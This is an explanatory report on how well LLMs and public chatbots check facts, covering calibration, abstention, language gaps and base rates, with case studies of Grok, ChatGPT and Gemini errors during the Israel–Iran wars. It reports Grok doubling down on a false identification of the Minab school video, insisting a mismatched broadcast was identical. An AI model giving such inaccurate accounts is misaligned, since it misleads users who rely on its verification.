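Part of this pattern follows from the scale itself. A model with a 20% chance of judging any claim one grade too high and a 20% chance of judging it one grade too low would grade a Mixed claim correctly 60% of the time. It would grade a True claim correctly 80% of the time, because there is no higher grade. Five such models, working independently, would all agree on about 8% of Mixed claims and 33% of True ones. The 8% is close to the Lenz result, but the 33% is well below the actual 54%, so claims at the ends of the scale are probably also easier to judge.

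A mixed verdict also requires a judgement about what matters. A politician who cited only the $11 billion estimate for the shutdown of 2018–19, for example, would be quoting a real figure but omitting that the economy later regained most of the loss. Two fact-checkers could agree on every figure and still disagree on whether the omission makes the claim Mostly True or Half True, and further searching would not settle their disagreement.

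AVeriTeC, the collection of real claims that Lu and Setiawan used to measure hindsight, labels such cases Conflicting Evidence/Cherry-picking. Its other three labels are Supported, Refuted, and Not Enough Evidence. The Conflicting Evidence/Cherry-picking label combines two different problems. Sources may contradict each other, as the BBC and Mehr News Agency did about Paul Pogba, or a claim may select accurate facts to create a false impression, as in the shutdown example. A checker handles the first by assessing the sources and the second by looking for what the claim omits, so a system could be good at one and poor at the other.

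Jordanov and colleagues note that human annotators had a kappa of 0.619 on AVeriTeC's verdicts. If chance agreement among the four labels is 25%, they agreed on about 71% of claims. AVeriTeC has been public since 2023, so a high score from a recent model may partly reflect answers it memorized in training.

Mixed verdicts also account for much of the disagreement between Grok and Perplexity. Wack and Warren had one of Perplexity's models judge 600 posts that Grok had assessed in early 2026. Grok had called 200 true, 200 false and 200 mixed. Perplexity contradicted 64 of the 400 true or false verdicts, or 16%. Of the 200 posts that Grok had called mixed, Perplexity judged 100 accurate, 67 inaccurate and only three mixed, and it could not resolve the rest. This is partly because the researchers told Perplexity to judge a post's central claim and ignore minor inaccuracies. They gave Grok no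 such instruction, so the two models may have read the same evidence the same way and still given different verdicts.

Removing the middle grades does not solve the problem. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2024 or earlier to label claims "true", "false" or "no verdict". They also counted a claim as false if fact-checkers had rated it partly false or misleading. GPT-3.5's odds of giving the expected answer were half as high for these claims as for plainly false ones. But "true" is not obviously the wrong answer to a partly true claim, and this scoring counts it as the same error as labelling a complete fabrication "true".

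### Differences between languages

Most of the tests above used English. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied a sample of 169,137 requests that X users sent to Grok from March to May 2025 and found that more than half were in other languages. In 17.8% of the requests, users asked Grok to verify something. The comparison by Renault's team covered only English, so it does not show how well the bots did for many of their users.

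Saju and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages from 2007 to 2024. The models, all now old, had no web search. GPT-4o was the most accurate, with 73.3% of its verdicts correct, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. It was therefore correct on about 42% of all claims, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5, which answered more often and made more mistakes.

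The researchers report detailed error rates by language only for GPT-3.5:

| Language | GPT-3.5's error rate |
|---|---|
| Serbian | 49.9% |
| Arabic | 46.0% |
| Polish | 41.9% |
| German | 17.1% |
| Dutch | 12.5% |

These large differences reflect more than language ability, because each language's claims came from different fact-checkers, who cover different topics and use different standards. If one country's fact-checkers rate almost every claim they cover as false, a model that tends to answer "false" will score higher in that language.

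Saju's team tried to separate these influences with a statistical model that included each claim's language, age, type and original verdict. The odds of a correct answer were still 57% lower in Arabic than in English, 50% lower in Italian and 42% lower in Polish. Italian and Polish have plenty of text online, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to fully explain these gaps.

All five models were less accurate on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions. GPT-3.5 got 41.2% of the claims stated as facts wrong, compared with 21.3% of those expressed as opinions. Saju and colleagues suspect that the models relied more on tone and plausibility than on knowledge. If so, a wrong unemployment figure would be harder to catch than an exaggerated opinion, because it sounds much like the right figure.

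Rothermel's team found that models do worse on claims from after their training ended, but Saju's study seems to contradict this. In that study, GPT-3.5 was 79.8% accurate on these newer claims and 66.1% accurate on older ones. Its training data cannot have covered most of the later events, so it may have been responding to how the claims were written. The result could also be due to newer fact-checks containing fewer true claims. Wack and Warren found that, across 39 organisations, true verdicts fell from 13% of output in 2015–18 to 5% in 2022–24. A model that leaned towards "false" would therefore be more accurate on the newer claims even if it were no better at judging them.

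### When most claims are true

The mix of true and false claims also affects how far a reader can trust a particular verdict. Suppose a newsroom uses software to check 1,000 statements, of which 900 are true and 100 are false. The software judges 90% of each kind correctly. It labels 90 of the false statements "false", but also 90 of the true ones. Half of its 180 "false" verdicts are therefore wrong, even though its overall accuracy is 90%.

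In general, if f is the share of claims that are false, a the accuracy on false claims and b the accuracy on true ones, then:

share of "false" verdicts that are correct = f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − b))

The table applies the same software to three collections of 1,000 claims.

| | 900 true, 100 false | 500 true, 500 false | 100 true, 900 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False" verdicts | 180 | 500 | 820 |
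| Of these, correct | 90 (50%) | 450 (90%) | 810 (99%) |
| "True" verdicts | 820 | 500 | 180 |
| Of these, correct | 810 (99%) | 450 (90%) | 90 (50%) |

Fact-check archives resemble the last column. In the collection from 39 organisations, only 8% of claims had a true verdict, or 11% with Mostly True included. The rest were false, misleading or only partly true. A "false" verdict from the software would nearly always be right on such an archive, so the test would not show the problem with "false" verdicts in the newsroom.

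The posts that people ask Grok about are closer to the middle column. Grok's verdicts were split almost evenly between true and false, and the share of each stayed near half when Wack and Warren used Perplexity's judgements to correct for Grok's possible errors. This estimate relies on two chatbots, and no human has established how many of the posts were true.

The share of claims rated true depends on who selects the claims. Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 fact-checks, the median share was 1.1%. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or no, rated 73.7% of its claims true. A system tested on a typical archive, where few claims are rated true, could wrongly flag many more true claims as false for Wisconsin Watch's readers than its test score suggested.

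An uneven mix of true and false posts can also make a comparison with humans misleading. *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues, 2026) compared four older OpenAI models with 25 students at the University of Bristol. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the models, was 67.2% accurate at identifying misinformation in social media posts, and the students were 70.1% accurate. But 88% of the posts were misinformation, so a program that labelled every post as misinformation would have scored higher than both. The students were also not professional fact-checkers, so the model's similar score is little evidence that it could do a fact-checker's job.

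Reporting accuracy separately for true and false claims avoids much of this confusion, because readers can then calculate overall accuracy for their own mix of claims. For example, when Bernardelle and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B without search, it recognised refuted claims much more often than supported ones. At the same rates, its overall accuracy would fall from 64% in that test to 40% in the newsroom, where 900 of the 1,000 statements are true.

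## Stated confidence and the option not to answer

A fact-checking system's accuracy is an average over many claims, so readers also need to know which individual verdicts to doubt. The system can help by stating its confidence in each verdict, or by abstaining, which means giving no true or false verdict when it rates the evidence as too weak. Both methods work only if the system's confidence is lower when it is wrong. In tests, this is often the case for familiar questions, but much less often for specialist questions and popular misconceptions, where a warning would be most useful.

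### Measuring calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its verdicts are right. For example, 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. The table shows invented results for 100 claims that a system judged true or false at three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Wrong | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
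| 95% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 9 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 points |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 24 | 76% | |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the verdicts:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |share correct − stated confidence|

Here it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10, or 7.5 percentage points. The system is overconfident at every level.

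A low calibration error does not guarantee that the confidence figures are useful. If the system had stated 76% confidence in every verdict, its calibration error would be zero, but a reader would have no idea which verdicts to doubt. The Brier score takes this into account:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Stating 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. The system in the table scores 0.164, while one that always stated 76% would score 0.182. The system in the table therefore has the better Brier score, although its calibration error is larger.

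A third measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence figures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that every correct verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score below 0.5 means that wrong verdicts tend to have higher confidence than correct ones. The system in the table scores 0.72.

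Two more measures describe a system that can abstain:

coverage = definite verdicts / all claims

selective accuracy = correct definite verdicts / definite verdicts

If the system in the table gave a verdict only when its confidence was at least 80%, its coverage would be 80% and its selective accuracy 66/80, or 82.5%. Raising the threshold to 95% would cut coverage to 50% and raise selective accuracy to 90%. Compared with giving a verdict on every claim, the 95% threshold would reduce the number of wrong verdicts from 24 to 5, but it would also withhold 31 correct ones.

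The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. Suppose that a correct verdict is worth one point, a wrong one costs c points and an abstention scores zero. A verdict with probability p of being right is worth p − c × (1 − p) on average, which is positive only if:

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong verdict loses as many points as a correct one gains, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong verdict loses three times what a correct one gains, the threshold rises to 75%. Poor calibration makes this rule less reliable. At the 75% threshold, the system in the table would still give the 30 verdicts it holds with 80% confidence, but only 21 of them are correct, so it would gain 21 points and lose 27.

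Developers can correct such overconfidence by testing the system on claims with known answers and rescaling its confidence figures. In the table, replacing 95%, 80% and 60% with 90%, 70% and 50% would reduce the calibration error to zero. But rescaling does not change which verdicts have the lowest confidence, so abstaining on those would prevent no more errors than before.

Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, found this pattern with Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. On trivia questions, rescaling cut the model's calibration error from 4.6 to 1.3 points but did not make abstention more effective. Of the methods they tried on this model, the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones had a calibration error of 24 points. Rescaling therefore helps products that display confidence percentages,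 but effective abstention depends on right answers getting higher confidence than wrong ones.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for a percentage or a rating, which works with any chatbot. However, the model generates that figure the same way as the rest of its reply, so the number may not match how often similar answers were right.

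A second method uses the probabilities that an LLM assigns to every possible next word or word fragment before selecting one. If the prompt asks for a one-word verdict, a program can add up the probabilities of "True", "true" and similar words, and do the same for "False". Totals of 0.85 and 0.10 would show a strong preference for "true". The method works less well for longer replies, because a model can express the same verdict in many ways and each wording receives only part of the probability. Some providers also keep these probabilities private.

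The third method is to ask the same question several times, with the model set to vary its replies, and measure how often they agree. If four out of five replies call the claim false, the confidence in that verdict is 80%. Five replies cost about five times as much as one. Agreement also measures only how stable an answer is, and a model that learned a false story in training may repeat it every time. Comparing different models' ratings, as in the Lenz test, can reveal uncertainty that this method misses.

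A chatbot's reply usually contains several factual statements, and one figure for the whole reply does not show which of them to doubt. Abbasli and colleagues therefore split replies into short claims and give each its own score:

confidence = α × (share of sampled replies that contain the claim) + (1 − α) × (score from a separate check)

The separate check uses either a model's rating or its word probabilities, and α sets the relative weight of the check's score and the share of replies that contain the claim. With α at 0.5, a claim that appears in six of ten replies and scores 0.9 in the check gets a confidence of 0.75.

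### Nine models and 5,000 claims

Researchers can also study caution by counting how often a model answers at all. Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Truth* for nine models from 2023 and 2024. They used 5,000 claims (2,967 false and 2,033 true) in 47 languages from 174 fact-checking organisations. They left out claims with mixed or disputed ratings, which are the hardest to judge. The models had no web search during the test.

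For most of the test, the researchers imitated ordinary users by adding a question such as "Is this true?" in the claim's language. A fourth prompt told the model to act as a professional fact-checker. Two people sorted each reply to the ordinary questions into "true", "false" or "other". They put any reply containing a word such as "probably" or "partly" under "other".

The smallest models answered most often. Llama-2 7B gave a definite verdict on up to 88% of claims, with a selective accuracy of about 60%. Answering "false" every time would have been correct for 59% of the claims in the collection. GPT-4o reached a selective accuracy of up to 89% but gave a definite verdict on less than 40% of claims.

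OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, came closest to combining the two strengths. It answered 72% of claims and was right on 84% of those, although Qazi and colleagues tested it only with the fact-checker prompt. The table converts these figures into results per 1,000 claims. It is only illustrative because its first two rows combine each model's highest or approximate figures, which may come from different prompts.

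| Model | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 528 | 352 | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 356 | 44 | 600 |
| o1-preview | 605 | 115 | 280 |

GPT-4o gave about an eighth as many wrong verdicts as Llama-2 7B, but about a third fewer correct ones. The larger models were also more accurate on the claims that every model answered, so GPT-4o's higher accuracy on the claims it answered did not come only from skipping hard ones.

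Qazi and colleagues also report a score that counts every abstention as a success. By this measure GPT-4o would score about 96% in the table's example, but a program that never answered would score 100%.

Qazi and colleagues liken the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill tend to overestimate it while skilled people underestimate theirs. They use coverage to represent a model's confidence and selective accuracy to represent its actual ability. They chose coverage because models' stated confidence is unreliable and word probabilities don't suit free-form replies.

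Coverage is only a rough substitute for confidence, though. Suppose a model knows the truth about 400 of 1,000 claims, answers exactly those and declines the rest. Its coverage is 40% and its selective accuracy is 100%, so comparing the two would suggest that it is badly underconfident, even though it judged its own knowledge perfectly. Coverage also doesn't show whether a model abstains on the right claims. A model that skips the claims it would have got wrong can have the same coverage as one that skips claims at random.

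The wording of the prompt affects coverage too. The Llama-2 and Mistral models answered much more often when the prompt told them to act as a professional fact-checker, although the instruction gave them no new information. Because "probably false" counts as no verdict, hedging lowers a model's coverage even when the hedged answers are right.

### Whether larger models are still more cautious

The newest models don't fit a simple rule that larger models abstain more. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a factual recall test from a company that compares AI models. The first version, which Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced in November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The company publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, or in plainer terms a guessing rate:

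guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

A rate of 50% means that a model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining or answering in part, on half of the questions it failed to answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Leading models released within a few months of each other therefore differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer.

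Very small models can be cautious too. Artificial Analysis reports that in September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest guessing rate on the earlier version of the test, at 1%. A model can achieve such a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, so the rate is little evidence of how much the model knows.

Training probably matters more than size. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. According to the 2025 announcement, one reason developers might train models to guess is that most tests reward correct answers and do not penalise wrong ones, so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that declines to answer when uncertain.

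The company calculates its own net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. The table shows approximate results per 100 questions, calculated from the October figures.

| Model, October 2026 | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |

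Argon and Opus have similar net scores but suit different uses. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels out one correct answer. If it cancelled out four, both Gemini models would score about 40, and Opus would fall slightly below zero. A researcher who checks every answer might still prefer Opus, because it supplies more correct ones.

The figures depend heavily on the questions. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a guessing rate of 15%, and the rate was 4% a month later. In between, Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that most models could answer, added new ones and corrected others.

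The test also measures recall of facts, whereas a fact-checker judges a claim and can usually search for evidence. A model that declines to answer a question about an obscure fact might still rely on a bad source. Nobody has shown that Argon's caution in this test carries over to verdicts on claims.

### Combining two signals

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) presents PCC, a method that combines two signs of doubt. The first is the gap between the total probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false" when it gives its verdict.

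The second tests whether the model's explanations stay consistent when the program asks it to explain a claim first as if it were true and then as if it were false. Given the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that knows the answer will write both times that the capital is Canberra, while one that doesn't may accept each assumption and contradict itself. A separate language model estimates the probability that each pair of explanations conflicts, and consistency is 1 minus the average of these probabilities.

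PCC then takes the harmonic mean of certainty and consistency, so a low value for either pulls the combined confidence down. For example, a certainty of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.3 give a combined confidence of 0.45.

Wang's team compared PCC with asking models directly on three collections of claims. Stated confidence was consistently too high. On scientific claims, PCC reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error from 23.5 to 12.9 percentage points. On claims that require several linked facts from Wikipedia, it reduced GPT-4o mini's error from 39.4 to 20.8 points. An average gap of 13 or 21 points is still too large for a reader to take a figure of "90%" literally.

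The researchers also used the two signals to decide when to search:

| | High consistency | Low consistency |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Answer from memory | Search for evidence on the contradictions |
| Low certainty | Identify what is missing, then search for it | Search repeatedly until the evidence is sufficient |

With GPT-4o, this system outscored four earlier ones on both true and false claims in all three collections. Its largest gain was on false claims in the Wikipedia set, where its F1 was 0.76 and the best earlier system's was 0.68. With GPT-4o mini, its advantage was less consistent, and it scored slightly lower than an earlier system on false claims in two of the collections.

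A weakness of PCC's certainty formula is that it gives the maximum value whenever the two most probable words mean the same verdict, such as "True" and "true". A model could therefore split 65% of the probability between those two words, assign 30% to "false", and still count as completely certain.

A more serious limitation is that the system does not search when both signals are high. A model that confidently treats a false story as true will give a decisive verdict and consistent explanations, so the system will answer from memory when a search could have corrected the error.

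### Misconceptions and specialist questions

Abbasli and colleagues found this problem with questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Their claim-by-claim method gave GPT-4o a calibration error of 41 percentage points on these questions, compared with only 0.6 points on trivia. The comparison isn't exact, because the trivia score came from repeated sampling and the misconception score from a model's ratings. But GPT-4o stated many of the misconceptions confidently, and its confidence scores reproduced the mistakes.

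Cross-examination, in which one model questions another about its answer to look for contradictions, had a much lower error of 11 points on the misconceptions. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that a system can't rely on confidence alone for such questions and needs an outside check or source. This matters for fact-checking because widely repeated falsehoods are the sort of claim people ask about.

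On specialist questions, a model may know too little to recognise its mistakes. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, on 500 questions from each of three medical collections. The study measured whether the model's confidence predicted which answers were right, and whether giving the model medical documents helped. For the AUROC figures, confidence is the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices.

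| Questions | Correct from memory | Correct with documents | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
| Broader health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

The model's confidence helped identify wrong answers on the first two question sets, where documents made little difference. On the specialist questions, documents helped a great deal, but confidence was no better than chance at identifying wrong answers. Searching only when the model was unsure would therefore have missed much of the benefit, and searching every time worked best.

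She's team then tested five confidence signals on 200 of the specialist questions. Three measures of word probability and the model's stated confidence all had an AUROC of about 0.39, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Sampling five answers scored 0.52, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. The scores below 0.5 may be partly due to chance, since the model got only about 30 of the 200 questions right, and one of these measures scored 0.51 on the full set. Five methods of correcting the confidence figures also failed, and the best scored 0.507.

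Part of this failure was inevitable because each specialist question had ten options, so random guessing would get 10% right. If the model could answer about 5% of the questions without guessing and picked randomly on the rest, it would score 14.8%, and nearly two-thirds of its correct answers would be luck. No confidence measure can identify lucky guesses, so under these assumptions even a perfect one would have an AUROC of only about 0.68.

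Luck explains less of the result for newer models. She and colleagues asked five models, including Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to state their confidence on 200 questions from each set. The models answered between 31% and 58% of the specialist questions correctly, but their AUROC scores were only 0.41 to 0.61. Qwen3.7-Plus scored highest on both measures. On the licensing exam, three models had AUROC scores above 0.8 and the other two were close to chance, but those two made only 8 and 18 errors, so their scores are imprecise.

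The questions were multiple-choice and the documents came from material for the licensing exam, so the size of the effect may differ for health claims and web search. Even so, developers cannot assume that a confidence threshold set on ordinary claims will work on specialist ones. Searching every time is safer if the search returns useful pages.

### Six abstentions

Even a system that can abstain may do so on the wrong claims. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, compared four ways of using GPT-5.4 on 95 claims from science, history, medicine and other fields. Three had to answer true or false. The fourth could search the web and academic papers, run code and return "uncertain" when it judged the evidence too weak.

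| Method | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 92 | 3 | – | 96.8% |
| From memory, with step-by-step reasoning | 92 | 3 | – | 96.8% |
| Web search | 93 | 2 | – | 97.9% |
| Several tools, with abstention | 87 | 2 | 6 | 97.8% |

The system that could abstain made two errors, the same number as plain web search, and gave six fewer correct verdicts. Since plain search was wrong on only two claims, it must have correctly answered at least four of the six on which the other system abstained. The type of source is a poor explanation for why the system abstained on these claims in particular. Yang describes abstention as a safety measure for weak evidence, and the system based five of its six abstentions on web pages, news or forums, but it based most of its verdicts on such sources too.

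Plain search was also better calibrated, with an error of 1.0 percentage point compared with 5.1 for the system that could abstain. Much of this difference arises because the scoring counts every "uncertain" verdict as incorrect. The Brier scores were 0.021 for search and 0.039 for the other system. Yang treated an uncertain verdict as a 50% probability, which scores 0.25. Six such verdicts add 0.016 to the average, which is nearly the whole gap.

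GPT-5.4 got only three claims wrong from memory, so abstention had very few errors to prevent, and this test doesn't show that it is useless. A fairer test would use claims that a model with search gets wrong perhaps a fifth of the time, and compare the claims the system chooses not to answer with the same number picked at random. If the chosen claims contain no more errors than the random ones, the system is withholding answers without improving reliability.

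Other systems have the opposite problem and rarely use the option to abstain, as with DeVerna's models when the relevant summary was missing.

### What a missing answer costs

A model that abstains avoids a wrong verdict but leaves the reader's question unanswered. In the illustration based on *Scaling Truth*, GPT-4o gave no verdict on 600 of 1,000 claims. At PolitiFact's average of about four claims a day, human fact-checkers would need five months to check those 600.

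Some readers get no answer more often than others. On Portuguese claims, GPT-4 gave a definite verdict only 27% of the time and was right on 81% of those, while Llama-2 7B answered 82% of the time and was right on 63%. Qazi and colleagues also compared 1,000 claims about richer countries, mostly in Europe and North America, with 1,000 about poorer ones. The larger models' coverage was 22% to 28% lower for the poorer countries, compared with about 12% lower for the two smallest Llama models. People asking about poorer countries therefore had to choose between a larger model that often gave no answer and a small one that was often wrong.

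People may choose the small models because they cost less. At November 2024 prices, checking 1,000 claims cost $88.75 with o1-preview, $2.22 with GPT-4o and less than ten cents with Llama-2 7B.

A reader can also mistake doubt for a verdict. Of the six claims that Yang's system called uncertain, three were true and three were false, so anyone who took "uncertain" to mean "probably false" would have been wrong half the time. (A later section covers how "unsure" verdicts affect what people believe.)

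The word "uncertain" can also leave the reason for the doubt unclear. Sometimes nobody has the evidence yet, as in the first days after the Kabul drone strike, and sometimes the evidence exists but the system's search missed it. An abstention is useful when the system states which of these applies, where it looked and what evidence would settle the question.

When a system has some evidence, a hedged verdict can be more useful than none. "Probably false, 75%" gives a reader something to act on, although Qazi and colleagues would have counted it as no verdict. But the percentage helps only if about three-quarters of such verdicts are right, and developers need to test this on the kinds of claims their users submit.

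## Confident errors in tools the public uses

Journalists and fact-checkers have recorded many wrong answers that chatbots gave without any sign of doubt. Most concern photographs and videos of breaking news, especially war. Investigators pick cases that are difficult or striking, so their reports show how the tools fail but not how often. Mantzarlis (*Who gets Grokked the most?*, 2026) strongly advises against asking Grok about fast-moving news, but adds that research suggests its verdicts may be right more often than wrong overall.

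Chatbots also look better on routine questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The 22 questions it scored covered topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. Typical faults were giving outdated figures and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

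### 312 answers about one video

The Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, studied Grok during the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Its report, *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, draws on about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish over four days. An LLM flagged nearly 130,000 of them as related to the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification. The findings on accuracy come from only a few of these posts, all viral.

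In the most detailed case, an AI-generated video that appeared to show Tel Aviv's airport in ruins reached 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged others to ask Grok. Grok told him it was "likely fabricated", but users kept asking, and Grok replied 312 times.

Grok's replies about the video contradicted each other, sometimes within the same minute. Some called the video fake. Others described the damage as real and attributed it to the previous month's Houthi missile attack on the airport, or placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok also listed "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" as words in the video, but the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. The failure therefore began with misreading the image, and news of a real attack then made the wrong answer look plausible.

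Before X attached a community note to the post, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. If each reply independently had a 31% chance of confirming this, three people asking would have had a 67% chance of getting at least one confirmation. Grok's replies are public, so a single confirmation was enough for anyone promoting the video.

Grok began citing the note within about a minute of it appearing and used it 67 times to reject the video. Grok's accuracy improved, although some replies still called the video real.

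A second fake video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok called it authentic in several replies and cited CBS News, *Newsweek* and CNN. These outlets had accurately reported that Iran had struck Israel, but Grok wrongly treated their reports as evidence that the video was real.

Grok was more careful with a written claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In the more than 170 replies DFRLab examined, Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. Grok could have rejected the claim, since the author had published the same post earlier as an April Fool's joke.

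### Before and after a fact-check

The community note helped Grok because it was attached to the post that users were asking about. A fact-check on another website is harder to connect to a picture. Full Fact (2026) tested whether chatbots could make that connection. It asked them about false claims and misleading images before and after it published its own articles on them, and recorded 39 major errors in five months, including some by Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Google's Gemini.

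Many of the errors involved AI-generated images, such as a picture of Earth supposedly taken during the Artemis II moon mission. Others involved real footage with a false caption, such as a fire in Glasgow that Grok and ChatGPT both identified as a scene from Tel Aviv. A few involved no image. For example, Grok wrongly denied that the political party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.

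The table shows four items that at least one chatbot still got wrong after Full Fact had written about them.

| Item | Wrong before the article | Wrong after the article |
|---|---|---|
| AI image of Earth from Artemis II | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| March from September 2025, presented as one from May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
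| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
| AI video of a cost-of-living protest | Grok | Grok |

The number of wrong answers on these items fell from 12 to five. Errors on other items disappeared altogether, including those about a fake photograph of a moon crater that three chatbots had called genuine. Publication seems to help, but some of the improvement may be chance, because chatbots can answer the same question differently from one day to the next.

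The five remaining errors are harder to excuse, because an article with the right answer existed. The chatbot either did not find the article or did not match it to the picture. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information* describes the same problem in Google's image search. Full Fact searched with screenshots from misleading videos that it had already checked, and the AI summaries above the results still gave false information about some of them.

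### Right and wrong about the same school

Grok sometimes finds the relevant fact-check and uses it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of a new war between Iran and a US–Israeli coalition, a missile struck a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed 160 children and five staff, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*. ASL19, the organisation behind the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh, reviewed the replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh between August 2025 and August 2026.

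Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on the day before the war, 147 times on the first day of the war and 214 times on the second. By the ceasefire on 8 April it had mentioned Factnameh 560 times, in 17 languages, with nearly two-thirds of the mentions in the first two days of the war. Factnameh had traced important footage to the school within hours, while many posts claimed that it came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Grok repeatedly cited Factnameh's findings to users who asked about the strike. It also used Factnameh's work to answer questions about AI-generated images, which supporters and opponents of the Iranian government were both spreading.

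The review leaves out every reply in which Grok failed to find Factnameh's work, and ASL19 gives no accuracy rate for the replies it did include. ASL19 also has an interest in showing that its fact-checks reach people through chatbots. Its practical advice is still useful, because a chatbot may be unable to cite an article it cannot open. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did.

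Other users who asked about Minab got wrong answers. One asked Grok, "Can you identify the time and location of this video? Be precise." Chandra (2026) reports in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* that Grok identified the footage as the Taliban's 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. When asked for proof, Grok linked to an NBC broadcast that looked nothing like the video. When a user pointed this out, Grok replied that the two were identical, down to a silver car.

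Grok told other users that the video showed a 2021 attack on a school in Kabul. It later gave some users the correct location, Minab. The reporter Nilo Tabrizy had meanwhile established this by matching the building in the video to its exact coordinates.

In one of the Kabul replies, Grok misjudged the evidence as well as misidentifying the video. It called the story of the Minab strike a hoax because the news came only from Iranian state media, without independent confirmation. Weak support for a claim is not evidence that the claim is false, so the correct verdict at that point was "not enough evidence".

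### Why the answers were wrong

In the first hours after an event, there is often no reliable report, and a tool can avoid error only by declining to give a verdict. Grok declined to judge the claim about General Qaani but not the videos from Tel Aviv and Minab. A related problem arose in June 2025, when the available reports were wrong. Users asked the X accounts of Grok and Perplexity whether China had sent military cargo planes to Iran, and both answered that it had, according to *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025). NewsGuard documented that Perplexity cited "multiple credible reports". Reputable outlets had spread the similar false story about Cargolux.

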